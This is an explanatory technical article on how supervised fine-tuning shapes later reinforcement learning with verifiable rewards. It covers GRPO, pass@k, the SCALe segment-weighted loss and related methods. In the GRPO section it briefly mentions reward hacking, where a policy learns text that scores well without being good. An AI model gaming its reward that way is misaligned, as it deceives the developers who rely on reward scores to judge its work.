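# How supervised fine-tuning shapes later reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

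## Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before its final answer. Developers commonly make one from an ordinary language model in two stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to reproduce worked solutions piece by piece. In the second, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes responses like the successful ones more likely. RLVR trains the model only on its own responses, and SFT largely determines what those responses are like when RLVR begins.

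### Tokens, policies and reasoning traces

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the prompt and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. *DéjàQ* (2026), which evolves training problems for language models, follows the usual convention of treating each token as an action, which makes the model itself the policy. The policy is written π_θ, where θ is the model's adjustable parameters. A checkpoint is a copy of those parameters saved during training. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes how Mellum 2's developers produced two SFT checkpoints, one "instruct" and one "thinking", and ran reinforcement learning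 separately from each.

A reasoning model responds with a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, followed by an answer. The prompt template in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a widely copied reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, asks for the working between "think" tags and the result between "answer" tags. These text markers let a program find each part. The text inside the think tags is the reasoning segment, and the part that states the final answer is the answer segment.

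### What the supervised loss rewards

An SFT example consists of a prompt x and a response y of T tokens. Training adjusts θ to lower the mean cross-entropy over those tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each term depends on the probability the model gave to the next token in the example, given everything before it. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, 0.5 adds 0.69, and 0.01 adds 4.6. Developers normally leave the prompt out of the sum. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes computing the loss on the assistant's responses, including tool calls, and masking the user's instructions and the tool outputs.

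The supervised fine-tuning loss rewards the model only for matching the example. It penalizes a different correct solution wherever it departs from the example, and it rewards copying a mistake in the example as much as copying a valid step. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of the example's next token lowers the total probability of the alternatives.

The formula also gives every token the same weight, unless the developer weights the two segments differently. This matters because the segments differ so much in length. The mathematics examples in DeepSeek-R1's main SFT dataset averaged 6,094 tokens. In a response of that length, a 60-token answer would contribute about 1% of the terms in the sum.

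### One step of GRPO

RLVR trains a model by checking its own responses instead of giving it example responses to imitate. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (Pang, Cao and Luo, 2025) defines the standard reward as a function that extracts the final answer from a response and returns 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the check can be a suite of tests. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe. Because the check covers only the result, a response with faulty reasoning still gets the full reward if its final answer is correct.

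DeepSeek used an accuracy reward of this kind, plus a format reward for putting the reasoning inside the think tags. It avoided neural reward models (separate networks trained to judge responses) because they are prone to reward hacking, where the policy learns to produce text that scores well without being good.

The algorithm that turns these rewards into updates is usually group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a value model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without one and compares several responses to the same prompt. A step goes like this:

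1. Sample a group of G complete responses, called rollouts, from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question and Pang and colleagues used 16.
2. Run the checker on each rollout to get rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

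4. Give every token in rollout i the same advantage A_i, then update θ so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative one less so.

In a group of eight rollouts with two correct answers, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If a correct rollout is 3,000 tokens long, all 3,000 get an advantage of +1.73, including those in any mistaken step that the model later abandoned.

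A correct rollout gets a larger advantage when fewer rollouts in its group are correct. If only one of eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and the seven failures get −0.38 each. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt in that step. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards such groups.

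Two brakes limit the update. In the full objective, as *DeepSeekMath* gives it, token t of rollout i contributes

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

and GRPO averages these contributions first over the tokens of each rollout, then over the group. Here ρ is the ratio between a token's probability under the policy being updated and its probability under the policy that sampled it. Once that ratio has moved past the clipping limit in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further gains nothing. The second brake, weighted by β, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference policy.

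That reference is usually the SFT model, so SFT can affect RLVR both through the first rollouts, which the SFT model generates, and through the KL term, which keeps the policy close to that model. But training doesn't have to keep the policy close to the SFT model. *Reasoning Curriculum* drops the KL term to encourage exploration, and DeepSeek periodically reset the reference to the latest policy during its long runs.

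### Entropy and pass@k

How varied the rollouts in a group are depends on the model's entropy. At position t, with v ranging over the vocabulary, it is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. A model with entropy that low at nearly every position will write nearly the same response each time. Low entropy is harmless in the middle of a word but matters at points where a solution could proceed in different ways. Developers can also adjust the probabilities during sampling with a temperature setting, which flattens them when high and sharpens them when low.

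Entropy doesn't measure whether the variety in a model's responses is useful. Researchers measure that with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reported that their model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. For one of their smaller models, the best sampling temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a large set of samples benefits from diversity.

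Drawing exactly k samples and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sized subsets that contain no correct response. For the group of eight with two correct, pass@4 comes to 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. The tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate of 0.25 and compute 1 − 0.75⁴, which gives 0.68. That shortcut is biased, and on average it comes out too low. The estimator has conditions of its own, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) restates: the samples must be independent draws from the model, and n should be reasonably large relative to k.

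### Why the starting point matters

Chen and colleagues give three example problems on which a single Codex sample passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Suppose GRPO were run on these problems with eight responses per group. A group would provide no signal if its responses all passed or all failed. For the middle problem, 77% of groups would contain at least one success. For the hardest, only about 4% would, rising to 27% with 64 responses per group. For the easiest, all eight responses would pass in 43% of groups. If the probability of passing were zero, no group size would help, because the model would never sample a correct response to reward.

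SFT does not have this limit. Its examples come from outside the model, so it can raise the probability of a solution that the model would almost never have written. It can also lower the probability of solutions that the model used to find, by favouring others. RLVR then selects from the habits that SFT leaves behind, the supervised prior. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) describes this selection as compressing pass@k into pass@1, so that answers that used to appear once in many tries begin to appear on the first.

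Sometimes a model needs SFT before reinforcement learning only to learn the output format. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that its base model did not reliably produce the required tags, which made it unclear what the grader should grade. A round of SFT fixed this before reinforcement learning began.

SFT can also leave RLVR with little variation among samples to learn from. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) ran 60 GRPO steps after SFT on synthetic tasks about diagnosing failed training jobs. The score rose by 0.22 points, with a confidence interval that included zero, and by 0.33 points on tasks unlike the training set. Most of the errors remaining after SFT were identical across samples, and the researchers think this probably gave GRPO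 too few differences to learn from. Sixty steps at a low learning rate is a short run, so a longer one might have produced a larger gain.

Training reward can hide the effects of a weak starting checkpoint. *Tulu 3* used PPO to compare RLVR from an SFT checkpoint and from a stronger one that had also trained on preferences between pairs of responses. Both runs reached the same reward on the training problems, but the one from the weaker checkpoint had to drift further from its initial policy to get there. Stronger starting models usually did better on the test set.

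### Where the recipe came from

DeepSeek had already combined SFT and GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, where accuracy on the MATH benchmark of competition problems rose from 46.8% after SFT to 51.7% after reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* made this sequence standard for reasoning models and popularised the name "cold start" for the initial SFT.

The same report also contains the best-known demonstration that supervised fine-tuning can be skipped. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, and its pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But R1-Zero's output mixed languages and was hard to read. To address this in R1, DeepSeek sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept those that were correct and readable, used another model to clean them up, and fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of them before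 starting reinforcement learning.

The report calls the motive for this cold start "primarily product-driven", but it also credits the cold-start data with better performance. R1 reached 79.8% on the same competition. The gap between 71.0% and 79.8% is weak evidence that the cold start improved performance, because R1 also went through a second round of SFT on about 800,000 examples and a second round of reinforcement learning.

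The two-stage description was thus a simplification from the start. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), leading commercial models now go through many rounds of training. The SFT stage has also grown. IQuest-Q1's SFT before reinforcement learning uses more than 290 billion tokens.

Kang and colleagues describe three conflicting views on using SFT before reinforcement learning. They attribute to DeepSeek the view that SFT is necessary, which R1-Zero contradicts if "necessary" means that reinforcement learning can't work without it. Meta warns in its report on the Llama 4 models that too much SFT may constrain the later reinforcement learning. Others find that reinforcement learning works better without SFT. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) reports a milder version of this last result, in which an SFT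 cold start left final accuracy about the same but prevented occasional collapses into garbled output.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), summarises the debate as of October 2026. The mainstream position is that SFT supplies basic reasoning behaviours and reinforcement learning refines them. However, the benefit of SFT appears to be conditional. Several of the negative results come from models that process images as well as text, and in one study of such models, SFT helped mainly when the base model was weak and could harm strong ones.

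Plain SFT followed by reinforcement learning has nonetheless performed well against methods that blend the two. The survey cites work by Limozin and colleagues that traced some of the blended methods' reported advantages to bugs in the training software. Once these were fixed, the simple sequence performed better. Researchers now argue less about whether to use SFT than about how to do it. Checkpoints from early in SFT seem to be better starting points for reinforcement learning than later ones, and a higher score after SFT does not guarantee a better model after reinforcement learning. Yet Yu and colleagues observe that most SFT methods have been designed and judged only on the score after SFT.

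## Weighting reasoning and answer tokens in the supervised loss

The supervised loss normally counts every token equally, so a long reasoning segment far outweighs the short answer after it. One remedy is to average the loss over each segment separately and choose a weight for each. Perek, Wiesel and colleagues at IBM Research (2026) did this in *Balanced Thinking* with a loss they call SCALe (Scheduled Curriculum Adaptive Loss). They then ran GRPO from the resulting checkpoints, which most studies of SFT methods don't do.

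### How little weight the answer carries

Perek and colleagues trained vision-language models on data from Vision-R1, a set of 200,000 image questions with reasoning traces. Its developers used multimodal models to describe the images in text, then gave that text to DeepSeek-R1 to generate the reasoning. On average, the reasoning is about 150 times as long as the response that follows it.

If an example has 1,500 reasoning tokens and 10 answer tokens, a uniform loss averages over all 1,510 equally, so the answer gets 0.7% of the weight. If the answer depends on one letter, and the model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.9, the mean loss rises by only 0.003.

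Perek and colleagues argue that this imbalance produces models that reason fluently but answer inaccurately. In one of their examples, a model trained with the uniform loss correctly counted two gas planets out of eight, then concluded that half the planets are made mainly of gas.

The 0.7% figure measures only weight, but a token's influence on training also depends on how well the model already predicts it. A token predicted with near certainty contributes almost nothing to the gradient, whatever its weight. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) examines the loss token by token on long reasoning traces. After SFT, a small set of high-loss tokens supplied most of the training signal. The most common tokens in that set were ones that steer the reasoning, such as those marking a logical transition. Routine arithmetic had low loss. Much of the reasoning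 segment's 99.3% of the weight therefore falls on tokens that teach the model little.

Answer tokens can be just as easy to predict. In most of the responses that Perek and colleagues print, the choice appears near the end of the reasoning and again after the words "Final Answer". During SFT, the model predicts the answer after seeing the example's reasoning, so if that reasoning also ends with the choice, the model only needs to copy a letter. Extra weight on the answer might then teach the model to finish and to stick to its own conclusion, but it is less clear that it would teach the model to reach better conclusions.

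### The SCALe loss

SCALe replaces the single mean with one mean per segment:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seg}} = -\frac{1}{N_{\text{seg}}}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{seg}}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$$\mathcal{L} = w_{\text{think}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{think}} + w_{\text{answer}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$$

Here N_seg is the number of tokens in the segment. Each sum is divided by N_seg, so a segment's total weight no longer depends on its length. An example with long reasoning therefore doesn't count for more than one with short reasoning.

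Perek and colleagues counted the closing think tag as part of the answer rather than the reasoning, because reasoning models sometimes keep reasoning and never reach an answer. This trains the model much more strongly to stop reasoning. If the 10 answer tokens in the example above include the closing tag, that tag carries 0.07% of the weight under the uniform loss. Under SCALe, it carries 5% at the start of training and 6.7% at the end.

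The answer weight stays at 1.0 throughout. The reasoning weight follows a cosine curve from its starting value, a, to its final value, b:

$$w(\tau) = \frac{a+b}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}\,\cos(\pi\tau/T)$$

where τ is the current training step and T is the total number of steps. In the experiments the weight fell from 1.0 to 0.5, so the formula reduces to 0.75 + 0.25 cos(πτ/T). It changes slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end. The answer's share of the weight is 1 / (w + 1):

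| | Reasoning weight | Answer weight | Answer's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform loss, 150:1 lengths | – | – | 0.7% |
| SCALe, start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| SCALe, midpoint | 0.75 | 1.0 | 57% |
| SCALe, end | 0.5 | 1.0 | 67% |

Nearly all of the change comes from averaging by segment, which alone raises the ratio of answer weight to reasoning weight from 1:150 to 1:1. The schedule then at most doubles that ratio.

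At the start, SCALe adds a large answer term but barely changes the absolute weight on a reasoning token, which goes from 1/1,510 to 1/1,500. But the optimizers commonly used for language models largely cancel the overall scale of the loss, so the ratio between the reasoning and answer weights matters more than either absolute weight.

Perek and colleagues justify the schedule as a curriculum. Early in training, when the model's output is unstable, they want it to learn how reasoning is structured. Once it can do that, they shift the emphasis to getting the answer right.

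### Accuracy before and after GRPO

The experiments used three open models, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Only the Qwen model had previously been trained for reasoning. The two tests were ScienceQA, which has multiple-choice science questions, and IconQA, which has questions about diagrams and charts. For SFT, the researchers used 6,593 science examples and 15,241 IconQA examples from Vision-R1 and trained for one pass through the data. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed.

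GRPO came next, with eight rollouts per prompt. The reward had two equally weighted parts. One gave 0.25 for each of the four tags in its correct place, and the other gave 1 for an answer that exactly matched the reference. The final evaluation used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with gains in percentage points.

| Model and test | SFT | SCALe | Gain | SFT + GRPO | SCALe + GRPO | Gain |
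|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 80.17 | 82.60 | +2.43 | 80.86 | 83.39 | +2.53 |
| LLaVA, IconQA | 67.47 | 68.25 | +0.78 | 68.21 | 69.17 | +0.96 |
| Gemma, ScienceQA | 85.77 | 85.92 | +0.15 | 85.18 | 86.37 | +1.19 |
| Gemma, IconQA | 64.80 | 65.83 | +1.03 | 64.33 | 67.80 | +3.47 |
| Qwen, ScienceQA | 85.00 | 85.52 | +0.52 | 85.08 | 85.82 | +0.74 |
| Qwen, IconQA | 71.38 | 71.91 | +0.53 | 74.26 | 75.58 | +1.32 |

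SCALe scored higher in all twelve comparisons. Perek and colleagues describe the gains as up to 3% after SFT and 5% after GRPO, but these are relative figures. In percentage points, the largest gains are 2.43 and 3.47, and the averages are 0.9 and 1.7. SFT itself had a much larger effect than the token weighting. On IconQA, ordinary SFT raised LLaVA's accuracy by 30 points and Gemma's by 28.

In every row, GRPO widened the SCALe checkpoint's lead over the ordinary one. The lead grew only slightly for LLaVA (by 0.1 and 0.2 points) and most for Gemma on IconQA, where GRPO lowered the ordinary checkpoint's accuracy by 0.5 points and raised the SCALe checkpoint's by 2.0.

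The abstract also makes the stronger claim, without giving timings, that SCALe alone matches SFT followed by GRPO in about one-seventh of the training time. SCALe alone was more accurate than SFT plus GRPO in five of the six rows, but in those five GRPO had changed the ordinary SFT checkpoint's accuracy by only −0.6 to +0.7 points. In the sixth, Qwen on IconQA, GRPO added 2.9 points, and SCALe alone finished 2.4 points behind SFT plus GRPO. The time saving comes from leaving out reinforcement learning, so a developer who stopped after ordinary SFT would save about as much.

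### Responses with no answer tag

Some of the accuracy gains could come from models finishing their responses more often. The evaluation takes the answer from between the answer tags, so a response without them scores nothing, however good its reasoning. Perek and colleagues report how often the tags were missing. In one of their examples, a Gemma model trained with the uniform loss kept switching between two lizards and never chose one.

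The next table shows the percentage of responses with no answer tags. The "explainable" columns divide the fall in that percentage by the accuracy gain in the same row. The result is the largest share of the gain that the extra finished responses could explain, assuming all of them are correct.

| Model and test | SFT | SCALe | Explainable | SFT + GRPO | SCALe + GRPO | Explainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
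| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 4.76 | 2.78 | 81% | 2.93 | 1.78 | 45% |
| LLaVA, IconQA | 2.54 | 0.32 | all | 0.09 | 0.05 | 4% |
| Gemma, ScienceQA | 2.93 | 2.08 | all | 2.68 | 1.54 | 96% |
| Gemma, IconQA | 2.20 | 1.68 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.05 | none |
| Qwen, ScienceQA | 2.33 | 1.54 | all | 2.58 | 0.94 | all |
| Qwen, IconQA | 0.58 | 0.53 | 9% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1% |

For Qwen on ScienceQA, finishing more often could explain the whole gain at both stages. It explains almost none of the gain on IconQA after GRPO, because GRPO nearly eliminated missing tags whichever loss came before it, and SCALe still led by 1.0, 3.5 and 1.3 points.

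Another way to separate the two effects is to measure accuracy only among complete responses. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) does something similar for models that no longer reliably write out their reasoning. It reports accuracy over all responses and accuracy over only those with a complete, non-empty reasoning trace. If overall accuracy falls while accuracy on responses with complete traces holds steady, the model still reasons well when it reasons, but does so less often.

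Dividing each of SCALe's accuracy figures by the share of responses that had answer tags gives a comparable measure. After SFT, this adjustment shrinks SCALe's average advantage over the uniform loss from 0.9 points to less than 0.1, and the uniform loss scores higher in three of the six rows. After GRPO, SCALe still has an advantage of 1.1 points and scores higher in five rows.

This second calculation probably understates SCALe's benefit a little. Models are more likely to ramble on hard questions, so a model that finishes more responses has more hard questions counted in its score. Even so, both calculations suggest that SCALe's measured benefit at the SFT stage may come largely from getting the model to stop and answer. That is useful, because a user who gets no answer has to run the model again, but it is narrower than an improvement in reasoning. The extra weight on the closing tag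 might be enough to produce this narrower benefit.

A checkpoint's tendency to finish its responses could also have affected GRPO. Perek and colleagues cut rollouts off at 1,024 tokens, although the SFT examples could be up to 8,192 tokens long. A rollout cut off during its reasoning would receive at most 0.25 out of a possible 2, for its opening think tag. A checkpoint that finished more of its rollouts in time would receive the tag rewards more often and have more of its answers checked.

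### Sampling error and missing controls

ScienceQA has 2,017 questions, and accuracy on it is between 80% and 86%. If two models' scores are independent, the 95% margin of error on their difference is about 2.2 to 2.4 points on ScienceQA and about 1.2 to 1.3 points on IconQA, which has 9,954 questions. Four of the twelve gains exceed these margins: LLaVA's two on ScienceQA, both narrowly, and those of Gemma and Qwen on IconQA after GRPO.

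The real margins of error are smaller, because both models answered the same questions and must often have been right or wrong together. If exactly one model was right on 10% of the questions, the margins would be about 1.4 and 0.6 points. Most of the IconQA gains, but only LLaVA's gain on ScienceQA, would then be too large to attribute to the choice of test questions.

Perek and colleagues report a single result for each configuration, and a second run with a different random seed could change a score by as much as some of these gains. Still, SCALe won all six comparisons after SFT, which is some evidence that it is the better loss. If the two losses were equally good and the six comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 64.

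The SFT-stage ablation is harder to interpret. To see what the schedule contributed, Perek and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with both weights fixed at 1.0, which keeps the averaging by segment.

| Test | Uniform loss | Fixed weights | SCALe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 85.00 | 85.18 | 85.52 |
| IconQA | 71.38 | 71.55 | 71.91 |

Averaging by segment added 0.2 points on each test, and the schedule added 0.3 and 0.4. These differences are too small to show which part matters more, since the schedule's gain amounts to about seven of 2,017 questions on ScienceQA and 36 of 9,954 on IconQA. The schedule appears to have contributed about two-thirds of the total gain, which would be surprising because the averaging does nearly all of the reweighting. The gap between fixed and scheduled weights was wider after GRPO, which Perek and colleagues attribute to over-correction.

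The scheduled model's reasoning weight falls during training and is also lower on average, at 0.75 over a full run, so the comparison changes two things at once. Training with a constant weight of 0.75 would separate the two effects, and a constant 0.5 would show whether the model needs the early emphasis on reasoning. A reversed schedule, rising from 0.5 to 1.0, would keep the average the same and change only the order. If it worked just as well, there would be little support for the idea of a curriculum.

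The results on missing tags suggest adding a control that uses the uniform loss with extra weight on the closing tag alone. Repeating every comparison with several seeds would also help. The experiments don't include text-only tasks, but Perek and colleagues plan to try them. The loss would need no modification, since it operates only on text tokens.

### Other losses that separate the segments

In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a text-only guardrail without reinforcement learning. A guardrail is a model that labels a user's prompt safe or unsafe before another model responds to it. Theirs writes an argument that the prompt is safe and another that it is unsafe, weighs the two, and then outputs a label and an explanation. The loss takes a separate mean for each component of this output, including the reasoning, label, explanation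 and fixed formatting.

The reasoning was at most 88 tokens long, far shorter than in Vision-R1, but it still appears to have outweighed the label in the loss. The scores below are F1 (a combination of precision and recall, out of 100) for models that Islam and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Dataset | No reasoning, uniform loss | Reasoning, uniform loss | Reasoning, separate means |
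|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 83.94 | 77.83 | 87.09 |
| WildGuardMix | 87.95 | 84.02 | 88.87 |
| ToxicChat0124 | 81.25 | 70.80 | 82.16 |

On all three datasets, adding reasoning under the uniform loss made the guardrail worse than one trained without reasoning. With separate means, adding reasoning made it better than the one without. Separate means beat the uniform loss in 34 of 36 comparisons, which covered two styles of reasoning and included tests on unfamiliar datasets and on the explanations.

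The last two columns differ in more than averaging, because the full loss also contains a term that pulls the reasoning towards the correct label. That term can't explain the improvement on AEGIS2.0, where removing it raised the score slightly, to 87.75.

Islam and colleagues also ran the constant-weight test that SCALe lacks. With every other weight at 1.0, they varied the reasoning weight from 0.05 to 1.0, a twentyfold range, and F1 on the AEGIS2.0 development set stayed between 87.9 and 88.4. They conclude that the benefit comes mainly from averaging within each component and much less from the exact weights. SCALe's schedule changes the reasoning weight by only a factor of two.

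This experiment may be less sensitive to the reasoning weight than SCALe's because the guardrail learned from reasoning that its own base model had written, so it had little new to learn from those tokens. Perek and colleagues trained their models to imitate reasoning from a much larger model, so the weight could matter more there.

*Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (Ghita and Desai, NVIDIA, 2026) uses almost the same loss as a version of SCALe with fixed weights. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to match a larger model's probabilities for each next token. Ghita and Desai average the mismatch separately over the reasoning and the answer, then weight the two means equally. They report that a companion study found this better than a plain average over tokens, and that an equal split was stable when they tried several splits.

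Ghita and Desai place the closing think tag in the reasoning segment, where it is one token among many. Some of their students failed to close their reasoning, but evidently for a different reason. To save memory and time, they trained on only the larger model's most probable tokens at each position, which often left the tag out of the targets. When they kept the top 13 or 26 tokens for one pair of models, the student stopped producing the closing tag and they couldn't score it. With another pair, they added the tags back by hand, which reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them.

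Twist and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which a segment has zero weight. They fine-tuned four reasoning models on science answers that had no reasoning traces. Ordinary SFT trained the models to imitate the empty reasoning, and they soon stopped producing valid traces. Leaving the empty reasoning region out of the loss prevented much of this, without anyone having to write the missing reasoning.

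Reweighting can also favor the reasoning tokens. *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) deals with data for training agents, where much of each response follows a fixed format. Its method compares the total loss on reasoning tokens with the total loss on boilerplate tokens and gives more weight to whichever group has the higher loss. This is usually the reasoning tokens, because models learn boilerplate quickly. The weights move closer together as the two losses converge.

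The disagreement with SCALe is partly about which tokens count as easy. SCALe's answer segment contains the one letter that decides the score, but also much boilerplate, such as the tags and the words "Final Answer". A method that adjusts weights based on the loss would tend to reduce the weight on this boilerplate once the model had learned it, whereas SCALe never reduces its weight on the answer segment.

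The same imbalance occurs in reinforcement learning, since GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. *CARE What Fails* (2025) addresses this, again for multimodal models. In successful rollouts, it gives answer tokens a weight of 1 and reasoning tokens 0.005, and in failed rollouts it gives reasoning tokens no weight. Even with so small a weight on reasoning, the answer would have only 57% of the total weight in a successful rollout if the reasoning were 150 times as long. SCALe reaches the same share halfway through training.

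### VCORE: a separate weight for every token

Splitting a response into two segments is a coarse way to find the tokens that matter. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VCORE*, ignore the boundary between reasoning and answer and calculate a weight for every token. They ask how much a small training step on one token would reduce the loss on the training data in general. To first order, this depends on how well the token's gradient lines up with the overall gradient:

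$$s_t = \langle \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L},\ \nabla_\theta \ell_t \rangle, \qquad q_t = \frac{\exp(\kappa s_t)}{\sum_j \exp(\kappa s_j)}$$

Here ℓ_t is the loss on token t, q_t is that token's weight, and κ controls how sharply the weights favour the most useful tokens. When κ is zero, all tokens have equal weight. This weighting gives the largest predicted fall in the loss of any weighting within a set distance of uniform.

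Calculating a separate gradient for each token in a long trace would take far too much computation. Gong and colleagues instead take a second batch of examples, shift the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers that batch's loss, and measure how much the loss on each token falls. They also rescale each update to keep training stable when it concentrates on a few tokens, because the loss spiked repeatedly without rescaling.

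Gong and colleagues tested VCORE on mathematics and programming with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and three sizes of Qwen3, using traces of about 3,000 tokens from DeepSeek-R1. Averaged over all models and tests, VCORE scored 31.0, against 29.0 for ordinary SFT. On tests in the domains they trained on, VCORE led by 5.3 points with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but by only 0.1 with the 8-billion one. They also trained VCORE with four combinations of settings for each model and domain and reported the best result, which would inflate its advantage if the other methods had no comparable search.

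One of their baselines is relevant to SCALe. They dropped 80% of the supervised tokens at random but always kept the final answer, which made the answer's share of the weight about five times as large. The average score was 28.8, almost the same as with ordinary SFT. So leaving most of the reasoning tokens unsupervised did little harm, and the answer's larger share didn't improve the score. But that share remained small. In a 3,000-token trace with a five-token answer, it would rise from 0.2% to 0.8%, far below SCALe's 50%.

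Gong and colleagues tested VCORE as a starting point for reinforcement learning, running 200 steps of GRPO on mathematics problems with the two smaller Qwen3 models. They compared it only with DFT (dynamic fine-tuning), which multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model already gives that token. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also bases its loss weights on the model's own probabilities.

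| Model and test | DFT | DFT + GRPO | VCORE | VCORE + GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, OlympiadBench | 62.91 | 65.13 | 66.17 | 67.51 |
| Qwen3-4B, SuperGPQA | 32.40 | 28.30 | 34.30 | 33.90 |
| Qwen3-8B, OlympiadBench | 65.13 | 67.95 | 64.84 | 68.84 |
| Qwen3-8B, SuperGPQA | 37.90 | 38.00 | 36.80 | 38.60 |

VCORE finished ahead in all four rows. Its leads on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, are 16 and 6 problems out of 674, well within sampling error. The clearest difference is on the 1,000 questions from SuperGPQA, which covers many academic subjects, where the smaller DFT model lost 4.1 points during GRPO and the VCORE model lost 0.4. Gong and colleagues suggest that DFT lowers entropy and so leaves GRPO less room to explore. They didn't run GRPO from an ordinary SFT checkpoint, so the experiment doesn't show whether VCORE prepares a model for reinforcement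 learning better than the uniform loss does.

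## Reward variance after supervised training

GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. Gong and colleagues suspected that low entropy after SFT leaves GRPO less room to explore, but low entropy hurts it mainly by making those rewards more alike. How much they vary depends on how often the SFT checkpoint solves each problem.

### Expected variance in a group

Suppose a correct rollout earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the model solves a certain problem with probability p. In a group of g independent rollouts, the mean reward r̄ is the fraction that are correct, and the variance of the rewards is r̄(1 − r̄).

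Over many groups, r̄ averages p and r̄² averages p² + p(1 − p)/g, so the expected variance is

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar r(1-\bar r)] = p - p^2 - \frac{p(1-p)}{g} = p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) uses this formula to explain why some heavily fine-tuned models get worse during GRPO. The last factor is 0.875 for eight rollouts and 0.98 for 64, so the variance depends mostly on p. The variance peaks at p = 0.5 and falls to zero when the model always fails or always succeeds.

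A group provides no signal if all its rollouts are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)^g, or all correct, which has probability p^g. When p is small, the second term is negligible. Half of the groups are then all wrong when (1 − p)^g = 1/2, which gives a threshold of

$$p^* \approx 1 - 2^{-1/g}$$

For eight rollouts the threshold is 0.083. The table also shows what happens at p = 0.02.

| Rollouts per group | Threshold p* | Expected variance at p = 0.02 | Groups all wrong at p = 0.02 |
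|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.159 | 0.015 | 92% |
| 8 | 0.083 | 0.017 | 85% |
| 16 | 0.042 | 0.018 | 72% |
| 32 | 0.021 | 0.019 | 52% |
| 64 | 0.011 | 0.019 | 27% |

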